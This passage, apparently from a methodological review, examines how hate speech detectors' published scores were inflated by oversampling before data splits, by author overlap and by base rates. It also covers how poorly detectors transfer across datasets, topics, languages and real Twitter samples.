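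Copying hateful tweets before the split also raises their share of the test set. In Arango and colleagues' download, 32% of the tweets were hateful, and tripling these raises the share to 59%. Any detector's precision rises when more of the texts are abusive. The corrected system has a precision of 74.0% and a recall of 77.4% on sexist tweets. If the test set had three times as many sexist tweets and the system made errors at the same rates, its precision would be about 90% and its F1 would rise from 75.5 to about 83, assuming that its false alarms are clean tweets, not racist ones. The larger share of hateful tweets could therefore account for a fair part of the inflation even without memorisation.

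After correction, the network had no clear advantage over Agrawal and Awekar's own simple models. Their support vector machine with single-word features had an F1 of 0.772 for racism and 0.758 for sexism, against 0.750 and 0.755 for the corrected network. The two experiments used slightly different downloads and numbers of folds, so these small differences mean little.

Oversampling can improve a classifier without inflating its scores. In *Statistical Analysis of Perspective Scores on Hate Speech Detection* (2021), oversampling the 2017 Davidson tweets raised F1 and recall for every basic classifier on a separately collected test set. Using a separate test set also prevents copies of the same tweet from ending up in both the training and test data.

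### The reproduction that repeated the mistake

Before Arango and colleagues published their corrections, Dadvar and Eckert (2018) reported in *Cyberbullying Detection in Social Networks Using Deep Learning Based Models* that they had "successfully reproduced" Agrawal and Awekar's findings. They used the same models and experimental setup, with help from Agrawal, and added a dataset of about 54,000 YouTube comments. The table gives F1 scores for a bidirectional LSTM with attention (a network that reads each post in both directions), shown as ranges across three kinds of starting embeddings.

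| Data | Agrawal, no copying | Agrawal, copying | Dadvar, no copying | Dadvar, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formspring, bullying | 0.44–0.51 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.35–0.50 | 0.89–0.94 |
| Twitter, racism | 0.70–0.76 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.76–0.78 | 0.97 |
| Twitter, sexism | 0.59–0.65 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Wikipedia, attacks | 0.74–0.76 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.95–0.96 |
| YouTube, bullying | – | – | 0.12–0.35 | 0.86–0.92 |

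Dadvar and Eckert also wrote that they tripled the abusive posts in the training data. But the same setup produced similarly large gains, so they almost certainly repeated the mistake. Copying comments gives a model no new examples of bullying, so it is very hard to see how copying alone could raise F1 on YouTube from 0.12 to 0.92.

They concluded that neural networks outperformed the earlier models, which scored 0.64 and 0.76 on the YouTube data. That is true only of the scores with copying, and without it this network did much worse than the earlier models. The improvement from oversampling was highly significant in their statistical test, but such a test can't show whether an improvement comes from leakage.

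Writing an experiment afresh is a better check than rerunning the original code, which can show that the authors reported their results honestly but will usually reproduce their bugs too. In *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, Klubička and Fernández (2018) rewrote the experiment for Waseem and Hovy's original classifier, a logistic regression on character n-grams. They had to guess several details, including how to encode the n-grams, and about 4% of the tweets had disappeared. They got an F1 of 0.71, against the original 0.74, so that result held up fairly well.

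### Recognising the authors

A correct split can still produce a misleading score if the same people wrote the training and test tweets. Waseem and Hovy's data has this risk because two users wrote 65% of the hateful tweets in Arango and colleagues' copy. Klubička and Fernández had described the problem in May 2018, although Arango and colleagues call it "previously unknown".

Arango and colleagues imagined a classifier that only recognises two accounts. It labels every tweet by the most prolific racist user as racist, every tweet by the most prolific sexist user as sexist, and everything else as neither. They say this would have a micro and macro F1 of 87%. These are the results for each class, using the shares they give and assuming, as they seem to, that the two users wrote no other kind of tweet:

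| Class | Share of tweets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 20% | 100% | 44% | 61% |
| Racist | 12% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Neither | 68% | 85% | 100% | 92% |

The weighted average is 87%, but the mean of the three F1 scores is 84%. Arango and colleagues may have used the other formula for macro F1 here, which averages precision and recall first and gives 87%, though their results tables use the ordinary mean.

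The difference hardly affects their argument, and including a third user strengthens it. By Klubička and Fernández's counts, a classifier that recognised the three most prolific users would have a macro F1 of about 93%, as high as the inflated score of Badjatiya and colleagues' system.

A text classifier isn't given the author of a tweet, but it can pick up an author's favourite phrases, topics and contacts. In *Predictive Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection on Twitter*, Kshirsagar, Cukuvac and colleagues (2018) noticed that their model sometimes seemed to learn usernames mentioned in tweets instead of the meaning. Mishra and colleagues tested this more directly by giving a classifier only the author's position in a network of Twitter followers. Its F1 on sexist tweets was 70.9, almost as high as the 72.1 for character n-grams.

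The labels also depended partly on who wrote the tweet. One of Waseem and Hovy's criteria allowed annotators to mark an ambiguous tweet as hateful if it contained an offensive username and was on a relevant topic. Klubička and Fernández note that the main author of the racist tweets had an anti-Islam username.

### Testing on unseen authors

To stop models from benefiting in this way, Arango and colleagues split the tweets so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets. They merged racism and sexism into one hateful class and averaged the results of three splits. Macro F1 was 43.9 for Badjatiya and colleagues' system and 34.9 for Agrawal and Awekar's. The first system detected 15.4% of the hateful tweets and the second 3.5%. A program that flagged nothing would have had a macro F1 of about 32.

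These scores are not directly comparable with the corrected ones, which are for three classes. The mix of labels also changed a lot:

| Split | Hateful tweets in test set | Clean tweets in test set | Hateful share of test set | Share of all hateful tweets used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 1,474 | 33% | 85% |
| 2 | 1,398 | 988 | 59% | 71% |
| 3 | 1,335 | 702 | 66% | 72% |

Arango and colleagues say that each training set contained at least 85% of the tweets in each class, but their appendix shows that those in the second and third splits contained less than 85% of the hateful tweets. If the systems had made errors at the same average rates on test sets that were 32% hateful, their macro F1 scores would have been about 52 and 44. So eight or nine points of the drop come from the label mix. The label mix can't explain the low recall, because recall doesn't depend on the share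 of hateful tweets.

A larger problem is that removing an author also removes that author's topics. In the third split, the training set included every author of sexist tweets except the most prolific one. Klubička and Fernández counted 1,320 sexist tweets by that user, so nearly all of the 1,335 hateful test tweets probably came from one person. A model could fail on these because it had relied on other authors' habits, or because this person wrote about something the others rarely mentioned. For example, about 14% of the sexist tweets in the dataset are explicitly about the cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, and a model trained mostly on arguments about the show may not recognise sexism in arguments on other topics.

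The experiment therefore shows that the models failed on hateful tweets by new authors, but not how much of their earlier success came from recognising people. Separating the effect of author from that of topic would require testing the models on tweets by new authors about familiar topics, and on tweets by familiar authors about new topics. This dataset probably can't support those tests, because so few people wrote most of its hateful tweets. Either way, sites can't rely on the original scores to predict how well the models will detect abuse by people who aren't in the training data.

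Arango and colleagues tried to repair the dataset by keeping at most 250 tweets per user in each class, which left 5,576 tweets, 1,490 of them hateful. They then added 1,430 hateful tweets from the 2017 Davidson data. When the training and test sets shared no authors, the two systems had macro F1 scores of 78.4 and 75.8. Arango and colleagues see this as a sign of better generalisation, but every tweet added from the Davidson data is hateful, so a model can do well by recognising which collection a tweet came from. This should be easy, because every tweet in the Davidson data contains a term from the Hatebase list. The repair also improved results on HatEval, a separate dataset, which is better evidence that it worked.

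Author information is often unavailable. Davidson and colleagues gave it to Arango's team privately, but HatEval's organisers refused, citing privacy law and arguing that hate speech detection should be about language rather than users. That is a reasonable aim for a detector, but researchers need author information to check whether a model achieves it. Replacing each username with a random number would let them keep authors separate without naming anyone, though someone could still identify an author by searching for a tweet's text.

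### How far the findings reach

Arango and colleagues studied only two record-setting systems and one main dataset, so their results are weak evidence of how common such mistakes are. They also kept the original settings, such as layer sizes, after correcting the experiments. Further tuning might have recovered some of the lost performance, but probably not 15 or 20 points.

Other published scores on these tweets were lower than the two record scores even before those were corrected. Kshirsagar and colleagues list weighted F1 scores from 0.74 to 0.87, including 0.86 for their own model. The two coding mistakes may not have affected these scores, but the problem with authors affects any random split of this dataset. The problem may be less severe in other datasets. For instance, Arango and colleagues' limit of 250 tweets per user apparently removed none of the hate speech in the Davidson data.

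Researchers continued to cite the inflated results after 2019. *Hate speech detection using static BERT embeddings* (2021) still described Badjatiya and colleagues' results as promising. *Cyberbullying Detection* (2024), a review, averaged the scores that researchers reported for each type of network, called this a fair basis for comparison, and concluded that the bidirectional LSTM was best. If any of those researchers had copied posts before splitting their data, the averages would include inflated scores. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2021) repeated their conclusions in an extended version of their study, which added experiments in English and Spanish.

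Pretraining is another possible source of leakage. In *APEACH* (2022), a study of Korean hate speech, the model KcBERT had an F1 almost four points higher than KoELECTRA's on comments from celebrity news, but only 0.15 points higher on newly written test sentences. KcBERT was pretrained on news comments, which may have included some of the test comments. That would be a milder form of leakage, because the pretraining text had no hate speech labels. KcBERT may also simply have learned how people write news comments, which would be a real advantage on that kind of text.

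### Checks for any paper

1. Find out when the researchers split the data. Oversampling, learning embeddings from labels and choosing features should all come after the split and use only the training part. Where the code is available, check it, since Agrawal and Awekar's description was correct and their code wasn't.
2. See which step produced the improvement and whether it could plausibly help that much. Copying existing posts shouldn't double an F1 score.
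3. Compare the result with a well-built character n-gram model and with other results on the same data. A score far above all of them may be right, but it needs an explanation.
4. Look for near-duplicates, especially retweets. About 30% of the hateful tweets in Waseem and Hovy's data contain the marker "RT". *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) describes a simple measure, which is to find the most similar training text for each test text, calculate the word overlap between the two, and average the results.
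5. Ask how many people wrote the abusive texts and whether any of them appear on both sides of the split. If the researchers kept authors apart, check that the test set still has a sensible mix of topics and labels.
6. For a pretrained model, ask whether its training data could include the test set. *HateModerate* (2023) dealt with this by testing only on newly created data that none of its models had trained on.
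7. Check which average the researchers report. Correcting Badjatiya and colleagues' experiment lowered the macro F1 by 20 points but the weighted F1 by only 14, because most of the tweets were neither racist nor sexist and the system still classified those fairly well.

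## What happens when a detector is tested on a different dataset?

Scores usually fall, often by 20 to 40 points, and this can happen even when the original experiment contained no mistakes. Testing on a different dataset is closer to real use than testing on the original one, because a site that installs a detector will run it on posts from outside the researchers' data.

Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, fine-tuned BERT on each of four Twitter datasets and tested each version on all four. These are the macro F1 scores, with the training data on the left:

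| Trained on | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The version trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets fell by 35 points on the Davidson data. The version trained on OLID scored 14 points higher on the Founta data than on OLID itself. (Yin and Zubiaga summarise the study as showing falls of 2 to 30 points, which leaves out both results.)

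The OLID version scored higher on the Founta data because those data are easier. BERT trained on the Founta data scored 0.93 on them. Comparing scores within a column is therefore fairer, since every detector in a column is tested on the same data. By this measure, training on another dataset lowered scores by between 2 and 41 points.

### Making the labels match

To test a detector on a different dataset, researchers first have to make the labels comparable, and most do this by reducing every dataset to two classes. Swamy and colleagues counted both hate speech and offensive tweets in the Davidson data as abusive, which together make up 83% of the tweets. (Their table gives 77%, which is the share of offensive tweets alone.) Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, counted only the hate speech, which is 6% of the tweets. The offensive tweets, more than three quarters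 of the dataset, therefore have opposite labels in the two studies.

Studies also differ on which of OLID's offensive tweets count as hate speech. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, counted only those that targeted a group, while MetaHate included all of them. Jaf and Barakat (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Public Hatespeech Datasets*, reduced the labels in ten datasets to "hate" and "not hate". They discarded texts labelled merely "abusive" as ambiguous, but in a dataset whose only labels were "offensive" and "non-offensive", they relabelled the offensive texts as hate.

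Gröndahl and colleagues ran five two-class detectors on tweets from the Davidson data that annotators had labelled offensive but not hateful. Four of the detectors flagged between 60% and 77% of these tweets. Gröndahl and colleagues see this as a failure to distinguish hate speech from offensive language. But two of the four had been trained on Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. An offensive tweet may well be a personal attack, so some of those flags were correct by the definition used in their training data.

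The fifth detector flagged only 11%, because it had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of clean text. Its training collection of about 2,400 tweets lacked most of the vocabulary in the new ones. On average, over 40% of the words in each offensive tweet were missing from its training data.

Even classes with the same label can differ in content. Yin and Zubiaga describe a comparison by Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, who averaged the word embeddings in each class of several datasets. The average for "hate speech" in the Davidson data was far from the averages for racism and sexism in Waseem and Hovy's data, but fairly close to the average for HatEval's "hateful" class. A dataset's contents also change as tweets disappear. Swamy and colleagues could download only 17 of the 1,972 racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's original data, so their test on that dataset was almost entirely about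 sexism.

### Flagging too much or too little

Karan and Šnajder (2018), in *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, trained a support vector machine on each of nine datasets, using individual words as features. They chose a simple model so that they could read its weights. Four of the datasets came from Wikipedia and shared many comments, so tests between those four mean little. In 46 of the other 60 combinations of training and test data, F1 on the abusive class was less than half the detector's score on its own dataset.

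A program that flags everything as abusive has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of the test set that is abusive. The table compares this baseline with a detector trained on reader comments from *The Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper.

| Test set | Abusive share | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on newspaper comments | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 32% | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
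| Fox News comments | 28% | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Waseem's activist labels | 15% | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia attacks | 13% | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Jigsaw's Kaggle set | 10% | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The newspaper detector did no better than flagging every text would have. About 63% of the comments in its own dataset were abusive, so it had probably learned to flag nearly everything. In the other direction, the detector trained on Jigsaw's Kaggle set, where 10% of comments are abusive, had an F1 of 0.05 on the newspaper comments, so it must have caught only about 3% of the abuse.

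F1 can therefore fall for two reasons. A detector may be unable to distinguish abusive texts from clean ones in the new dataset, or it may rank them tolerably well but flag far too many or too few. A site could reduce the second problem by moving the threshold. Karan and Šnajder don't report AUC, which would have helped to separate the two causes.

The same question hangs over Gröndahl and colleagues' results. They retrained four models on each of four datasets, and when the training and test texts came from the same dataset, the models' macro F1 scores never differed by more than seven points. When they applied trained detectors to other datasets, scores fell by 19 to 69 points. In tests from one Twitter dataset to another, six of the eight falls were larger than 30 points. They concluded that the type of data and the labels matter more than the model's architecture. (They also found that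 simple disguises could fool the detectors.)

That conclusion fits the results, but the largest drops in score look suspicious. Three networks trained on tweets scored 0.11 to 0.14 on Wikipedia comments. A program that flagged nothing would score 0.47 there, and one that flagged everything would score 0.10, so the networks must have flagged nearly every comment. This is strange, because all three had trained mostly on clean or non-hateful tweets, and one of them was the detector that treated unknown words as clean. Swapped labels could produce the same pattern, so the drops between Twitter datasets are safer evidence.

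Arango and colleagues found the opposite fault when they trained the two record-setting systems on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and tested them on HatEval. The systems, which had published scores of over 0.90, caught only 12.5% and 13.2% of the hateful tweets. Their F1 scores on the hateful class were 0.21 and 0.22.

### Which training data transfer best?

Yin and Zubiaga's 2021 review covers the early studies of generalisation. They searched Google Scholar for terms such as "cross-dataset" and "generalisability", followed references and citations, and included all eight relevant studies they found. Seven of these used Waseem and Hovy's data, so the evidence depends heavily on a dataset with unusual faults.

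Yin and Zubiaga blame poor transfer on non-standard spelling and vocabulary, small and biased datasets, and implicit abuse. Pretraining doesn't fully solve the vocabulary problem, because the books and Wikipedia articles used to train BERT may contain a code word only in its innocent sense. They explain how each obstacle could lower a score but don't estimate how much each contributes, which would be difficult because the studies used different models and datasets.

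They also found that researchers disagree about what makes good training data. Swamy and colleagues concluded that a larger share of abusive posts helps a detector generalise. Yin and Zubiaga support this with Karan and Šnajder's results, in which the newspaper comments and Kumar and colleagues' aggression data, both with high shares of abuse, transferred best. But as the table shows, the newspaper detector's advantage came from flagging nearly everything, which isn't a useful kind of generalisation.

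Swamy and colleagues' own evidence is better but limited. A detector trained on the Davidson data, which is mostly abusive, did as well on the Founta tweets as one trained on OLID, which is one third abusive, but scored seven points higher on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. The four datasets also differ in size, topic and definition, so these results can't show that the share of abuse made the difference.

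Wiegand and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their tests, classifiers trained on the two datasets with the smallest shares of abuse, Jigsaw's Kaggle set and the Founta data, did best on other datasets. For each test dataset, the table gives the macro F1 of their FastText classifier when trained on the same dataset and its best score when trained on a different one.

| Test set | Same dataset | Best other dataset | Gap, in points |
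|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 87.3 | 85.8 (Kaggle) | 1.5 |
| Kaggle | 88.2 | 84.7 (Founta) | 3.5 |
| Warner and Hirschberg | 71.8 | 66.1 (Founta) | 5.7 |
| Razavi | 83.3 | 76.2 (Kaggle) | 7.1 |
| Kumar | 70.4 | 62.5 (Kaggle) | 7.9 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 80.5 | 64.8 (Founta) | 15.7 |

Wiegand and colleagues attribute better transfer to less biased sampling and more explicit abuse. The two occurred together in their six datasets, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but a later study by Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) suggests that explicitness matters a lot. They trained four kinds of model on nine datasets and found that labels such as "toxic", "abusive" and "offensive" transferred better than "hate speech". Swearing and direct insults are similar across datasets, but hate speech depends more on whom it attacks and what people say about them, so less of what a detector learns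 about it applies to a new dataset.

Caselli and colleagues offer a third explanation. A BERT model trained on their dataset did better on HatEval than one trained on HatEval itself, which they attributed to careful annotation and a larger dataset. But BERT trained on HatEval does so badly on HatEval's test set that it was easy to beat.

### Topic, platform and target

A change of platform alone doesn't necessarily lower a detector's score much. Jigsaw's comments come from Wikipedia and Founta's texts from Twitter, yet Wiegand and colleagues' classifier lost only a few points when trained on one and tested on the other. It lost 26 points when trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and tested on Founta's, although both datasets are from Twitter. The difference probably comes from topics and definitions. The classifier had learned to associate football and the cooking show with abuse, which doesn't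 help it find ordinary insults.

A detector can fail on a new dataset even when the platform and broad subject are the same. Antypas and Camacho-Collados fine-tuned BERTweet, a language model pretrained on tweets, on a dataset about sexism. It got a macro F1 of 87 on that dataset but 52 on Waseem's activist-labelled tweets, where most of the hateful tweets are also sexist. The sexism dataset used the phrase "call me sexist, but" to find tweets, and its annotators labelled them with the help of psychological scales of sexism. A detector trained on tweets that people introduce as possibly sexist may miss sexist tweets that lack such an introduction.

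*How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (Yoder, Ng and colleagues, 2022) used ten collections to isolate the effect of the targeted group. Each contained hate speech against one group, such as women, Jews, or Muslims and Arabs. Each also drew equally on the same four datasets and had the same 30% share of hate speech, so differences in platform, definition and base rate shouldn't matter much. F1 on the hateful class was often above 0.70 when the group was the same in training and testing, and below 0.40 when it changed.

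Detectors transferred better within a broad category, such as race or religion, than between categories. They did especially badly when trained on hate speech about race or religion and tested on hate speech about gender and sexuality. Whether the targeted group was socially dominant mattered less, and removing hate speech against white people, men and Christians from the training data didn't consistently improve the detectors.

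The drop may be exaggerated. Yoder and colleagues copied some of the hate speech to fill the smaller collections, and they describe doing this before splitting the data into training and test sets. If they worked in that order, copies of the same post could be in both sets, which would inflate the scores when the target group stays the same.

*Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) found a much smaller effect. It divided English and Turkish tweets into five domains (religion, gender, racism, politics and sports), then tested detectors on domains they hadn't trained on. On average, the English detectors performed 96% as well as detectors trained on the tested domain, and the Turkish ones 92% as well. All the tweets came from one project with one set of labelling rules. The domains are also broader than Yoder and colleagues' groups, so the "religion" training data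 already included attacks on several of those groups. Both studies found that the subject affects performance, but the size of the effect depends on how researchers divide the data.

### Changing vocabulary

The 2016 Yahoo experiment suggested that detectors get worse as language changes. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Florio and colleagues in which macro F1 fell by more than 10–15% on tweets from a period far in time from the training data. As in the Yahoo experiment, a change in topics or in the share of hate speech can cause part of such a fall.

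One cause, studied by Franzese and colleagues, is that ordinary words can acquire a hateful or derogatory sense while keeping the old one. "Snowflake" can be an insult, but it still appears in weather reports. Such words are harder for a detector than new slurs. A detector trained before the change will probably classify the insult as harmless. One trained afterwards, on a dataset with many political arguments and few weather reports, may flag a weather report as abusive.

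They started with 21,263 entries from nine lists of offensive words and kept those that had both a neutral and an offensive definition in Wiktionary. They also required each word to appear at least four times in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and at least four times in online posts from 2001 to 2024. They then used language models to assess the remaining 2,503 words. In one step, they gave a model the definitions without the word, so that the word's current reputation couldn't affect the result. Further filtering and manual checks left 19 words.

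The 19 words are a carefully chosen list for future tests, but they don't measure how quickly hateful language changes. Most of the modern posts come from extremist forums, while the older texts are newspapers whose editors rarely printed insults. Franzese and colleagues acknowledge that a word could therefore seem to have become offensive when people had been using it that way in speech for decades. They also excluded very common words. Nobody has yet shown how much the listed words contribute to detectors' errors.

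### Other languages

Datasets in different languages usually differ in other ways too. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-3-8B separately on hate speech data in 14 languages and tested each version on all 14. They balanced the classes and, where they had enough data, used about 9,000 training texts per language. When the model was trained and tested in the same language, its macro F1 was between 75 and 96.

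Some detectors worked well on a language they weren't trained on. One trained on Urdu scored 85 on Hindi, the same as one trained on Hindi. The Persian dataset had only about 2,000 training texts, and detectors trained on Arabic or Indonesian did better on Persian than the one trained on it. Other detectors did poorly on a new language. One trained on Chinese scored 38 on Arabic, where half the test texts were hateful and giving every text the same label would have scored 33.

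Among the factors that Bokaei and colleagues measured, similarity between languages best predicted how well a detector transferred. They hypothesize that shared culture may also play a part. The effects of language and dataset are hard to separate, because each language has its own data, with its own annotators and rules. Detectors transferred well among English, French, Spanish and German, but the data for all four came from the same 2024 collection, so similarity between the languages may not fully explain the result.

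They also tried training on several languages at once. These are some of the scores:

| Test language | Its own data | All 14 languages | Equal amounts of all 14 | A cluster that transfers well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |

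Merging all the data improved scores for English and most of the European languages but sharply lowered them for Persian, Malay, Bengali and Hindi. Bokaei and colleagues link this to a lack of data, but that can't explain Bengali's drop, because Bengali had as many training texts as English. They also write that using equal amounts of each language gave most low-resource languages small gains, but in their own results Persian, Malay and Bengali still lost 10 to 15 points.

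Training on a cluster of languages did better and did not lower the score for any of them. The average gain was about three points when calculated from the published scores, although the text of the paper gives 5.62. Bokaei and colleagues chose the clusters using test results, so some of the gain may come from combinations that happened to work on these test sets.

### Do the remedies work?

The most obvious remedy is to merge datasets in one language. Antypas and Camacho-Collados combined 13 collections of English tweets and averaged macro F1 over 12 test sets. Their best model, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on tweets, scored 70.7 when trained on the merged data and 61.0 when trained on the best single dataset. When they cut the merged data to the size of that single dataset, the model scored 64.0. This suggests that about three points of the gain came from variety and the rest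 from quantity.

However, half of the 9.7-point average gain comes from one dataset with an odd test set. The dataset covers prejudice against East Asian people during the pandemic, and only 21 of its 767 test tweets are clean. Without it, the advantage of variety at equal size disappears for the best model (65.4 against 65.7) and for ordinary RoBERTa. BERTweet still gains about 7.5 points, so variety may help, but not reliably.

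A more basic problem is that the merged detector had trained on part of nearly every dataset in the average, so for that detector the average was not a cross-dataset test. Antypas and Camacho-Collados also tested it on 171 new tweets. On these, the four neural models scored 0 to 4.4 points higher when trained on all the data than when trained on the best single dataset. Training on smaller, balanced samples of the merged data worked better still. But only 20 of the new tweets were hateful and one person had labelled them, so a few different labels could have reversed the ranking.

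A gentler approach lets a detector learn what datasets have in common without pretending that they are the same. Karan and Šnajder used a method called "frustratingly easy" domain adaptation, which gives every word three weights: a general one, one for the site's own data and one for the borrowed data. For a comment with word counts x, the scores are

own data: (w_general + w_own) · x

borrowed data: (w_general + w_borrowed) · x

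Adding Kumar and colleagues' aggression data to Waseem's activist-labelled tweets raised F1 from 0.68 to 0.73, the largest gain in the study. Common insults received high general weights, while terms specific to the sexist tweets received high weights only for Waseem's data. The method made little difference for several datasets, and it always lowered scores on the newspaper comments, by 4 to 21 points.

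Multi-task training applies a similar idea to neural networks. Waseem, Thorne and Bingel (2018) trained one network on two datasets, with shared lower layers and a separate final layer for each dataset. According to Yin and Zubiaga, this network matched networks trained on a single dataset and clearly beat one trained on the merged datasets. It also gave usable predictions on both datasets. Multi-task training is therefore a safer way to combine data with different definitions, though someone still has to decide which final layer to use on a new site.

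Arango and colleagues' repair of Waseem and Hovy's data, which limited the tweets per user and added hateful tweets from the Davidson data, raised F1 on HatEval's hateful class from 0.21 to 0.53 for Badjatiya and colleagues' system and from 0.22 to 0.62 for Agrawal and Awekar's. But flagging every tweet there would score 0.59. The changes in the two error rates are more informative:

| | Hateful tweets caught | Clean tweets wrongly flagged |
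|---|---|---|
| Badjatiya, original data | 12.5% | 4.1% |
| Badjatiya, repaired data | 64.4% | 57.6% |
| Agrawal, original data | 13.2% | 6.5% |
| Agrawal, repaired data | 87.3% | 67.5% |

After the repair, Badjatiya and colleagues' system flagged far more tweets but was no better at telling hateful tweets from clean ones. Agrawal and Awekar's system improved, but it still flagged two thirds of the clean tweets. The F1 scores therefore seem to overstate the repair's success. The repair also changed several things at once, so the second system's improvement may have come from the new tweets, the larger share of hateful tweets among them, or the limit on users.

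Labelling some local data probably helps more than any of these. Karan and Šnajder concluded that a small dataset from the right source beats a very large one from elsewhere. Some of their examples are weak, because the detectors trained on small datasets barely beat flagging everything. Waseem's activist-labelled tweets are a stronger example. On these tweets, a simple word-based detector had an F1 of 0.68 when trained on about 4,800 tweets from the same dataset, but only 0.25 when trained on more than 140,000 Wikipedia comments.

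## How well do detectors work on ordinary posts?

Detectors work much less well on ordinary posts than most test scores suggest, and a large part of the reason is that hateful posts are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. This is what happens when it reads 10,000 posts:

| Hateful share | Hateful posts caught | Other posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
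| 30% | 2,400 | 350 | 87% |
| 0.7% | 56 | 497 | 10% |

In both rows, the detector catches 80% of the hate and wrongly flags one harmless post in 20, but in the second row about nine in ten of its flags are wrong. To reach 87% precision there while still catching 80% of the hate, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 1,200.

### A day on Twitter

The 0.7% is the average hateful share in HateDay, a dataset that Manuel Tonneau and colleagues released in 2024 and revised in 2025. They drew 240,000 tweets at random from those posted on 21 September 2022. The tweets cover eight languages, plus four countries where most tweets were in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three annotators judged each tweet.

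The team then ran publicly available detectors on these tweets. The detectors' mean average precision was 9.4%, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020). The team concluded that the detectors made too many mistakes to remove posts without human review. They also prompted some small language models from 2024, but those results are a poor guide to current models.

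### How much of the gap is arithmetic?

Average precision falls from 87.2% to 9.4%, but these scores aren't directly comparable. A random ranking has an average precision of about the base rate, and the three tests have very different base rates.

| Test set | Hateful share | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 69% | 87.2% |
| Academic datasets | About 5% to 54% | 40% |
| HateDay | 0.7% | 9.4% |

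The hateful share of the academic data is a range because the test data combine many collections. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, found 75 available hate speech datasets in the same eight languages. The merged English ones, published as the *English Hate Speech Superset*, contain 338,072 texts. About 6% of the 2017 Davidson tweets in the Superset are hateful, compared with 54% of its adversarial texts from *Learning from the Worst*. MetaHate, a similar merged dataset, is 20.6% hateful, so roughly 20% to 40% seems a fair guess for the academic data as a whole.

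On HateDay, the detectors scored about 13 times as high as a random ranking would, but on HateCheck only 1.3 times as high. This comparison is unfair to the HateCheck results instead, because even a perfect score there is only 1.45 times the random one.

It is more useful to ask what would happen to a detector with a score of 87% on HateCheck if its ability to rank texts stayed the same and only the hateful share fell to 0.7%. The answer depends on where it makes its mistakes. Consider two imaginary detectors:

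- One ranks 41% of the hateful texts above everything else and puts the remaining texts in random order. Its average precision falls from 87% to 42%.
- The other puts two thirds of the harmless texts at the bottom and mixes the remaining third at random with all the hateful ones. Its average precision falls from 87% to 2%.

The real figure of 9.4% is between these two. The drop could therefore come entirely from hateful posts being rarer among real tweets, or the detectors could also be worse at ranking real tweets. We can't tell which from the averages. The same is true of the academic datasets. If 20% of those texts are hateful, an average precision of 40% could fall to about 2% on real tweets even if the detectors ranked them just as well.

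A follow-up by much of the same team suggests that detectors rank tweets fairly well. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day, two thirds of them chosen at random and the rest weighted towards tweets that drew early likes, replies and shares. They counted a tweet as hateful only if it broke Twitter's own policy, which probably explains why the average share of hateful tweets was just 0.29%. With the best detector for each language, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores.

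Flagging that top 3.2% would give a precision of about 4.5%. If 69% of the tweets were hateful, as in HateCheck, a detector with the same error rates would have a precision of 97%.

So HateDay doesn't prove that detectors lose most of their skill on ordinary tweets. But its practical conclusion still holds. A moderator who deletes every flagged post will mostly delete posts that aren't hateful, whether that's because hateful posts are rare or because the model is bad.

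### Offensive tweets, languages and targets

The most common mistake is confusing offensive tweets with hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues found that, of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% were offensive but did not attack a protected group. Other false alarms quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. Swearing is much more common than hate speech in ordinary posts, so a detector that gives slightly too much weight to swearing will produce many false alarms.

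Detectors' performance also differs between languages. The table shows the best detector for each language in the 2026 study. In every language, it was Perspective API's score for attacks on identity.

| Language | Hateful share | Hateful tweets in sample | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 181 | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 151 | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 97 | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 76 | 0.08 |
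| German | 0.25% | 74 | 0.12 |
| English | 0.19% | 58 | 0.11 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 37 | 0.08 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 32 | 0.21 |

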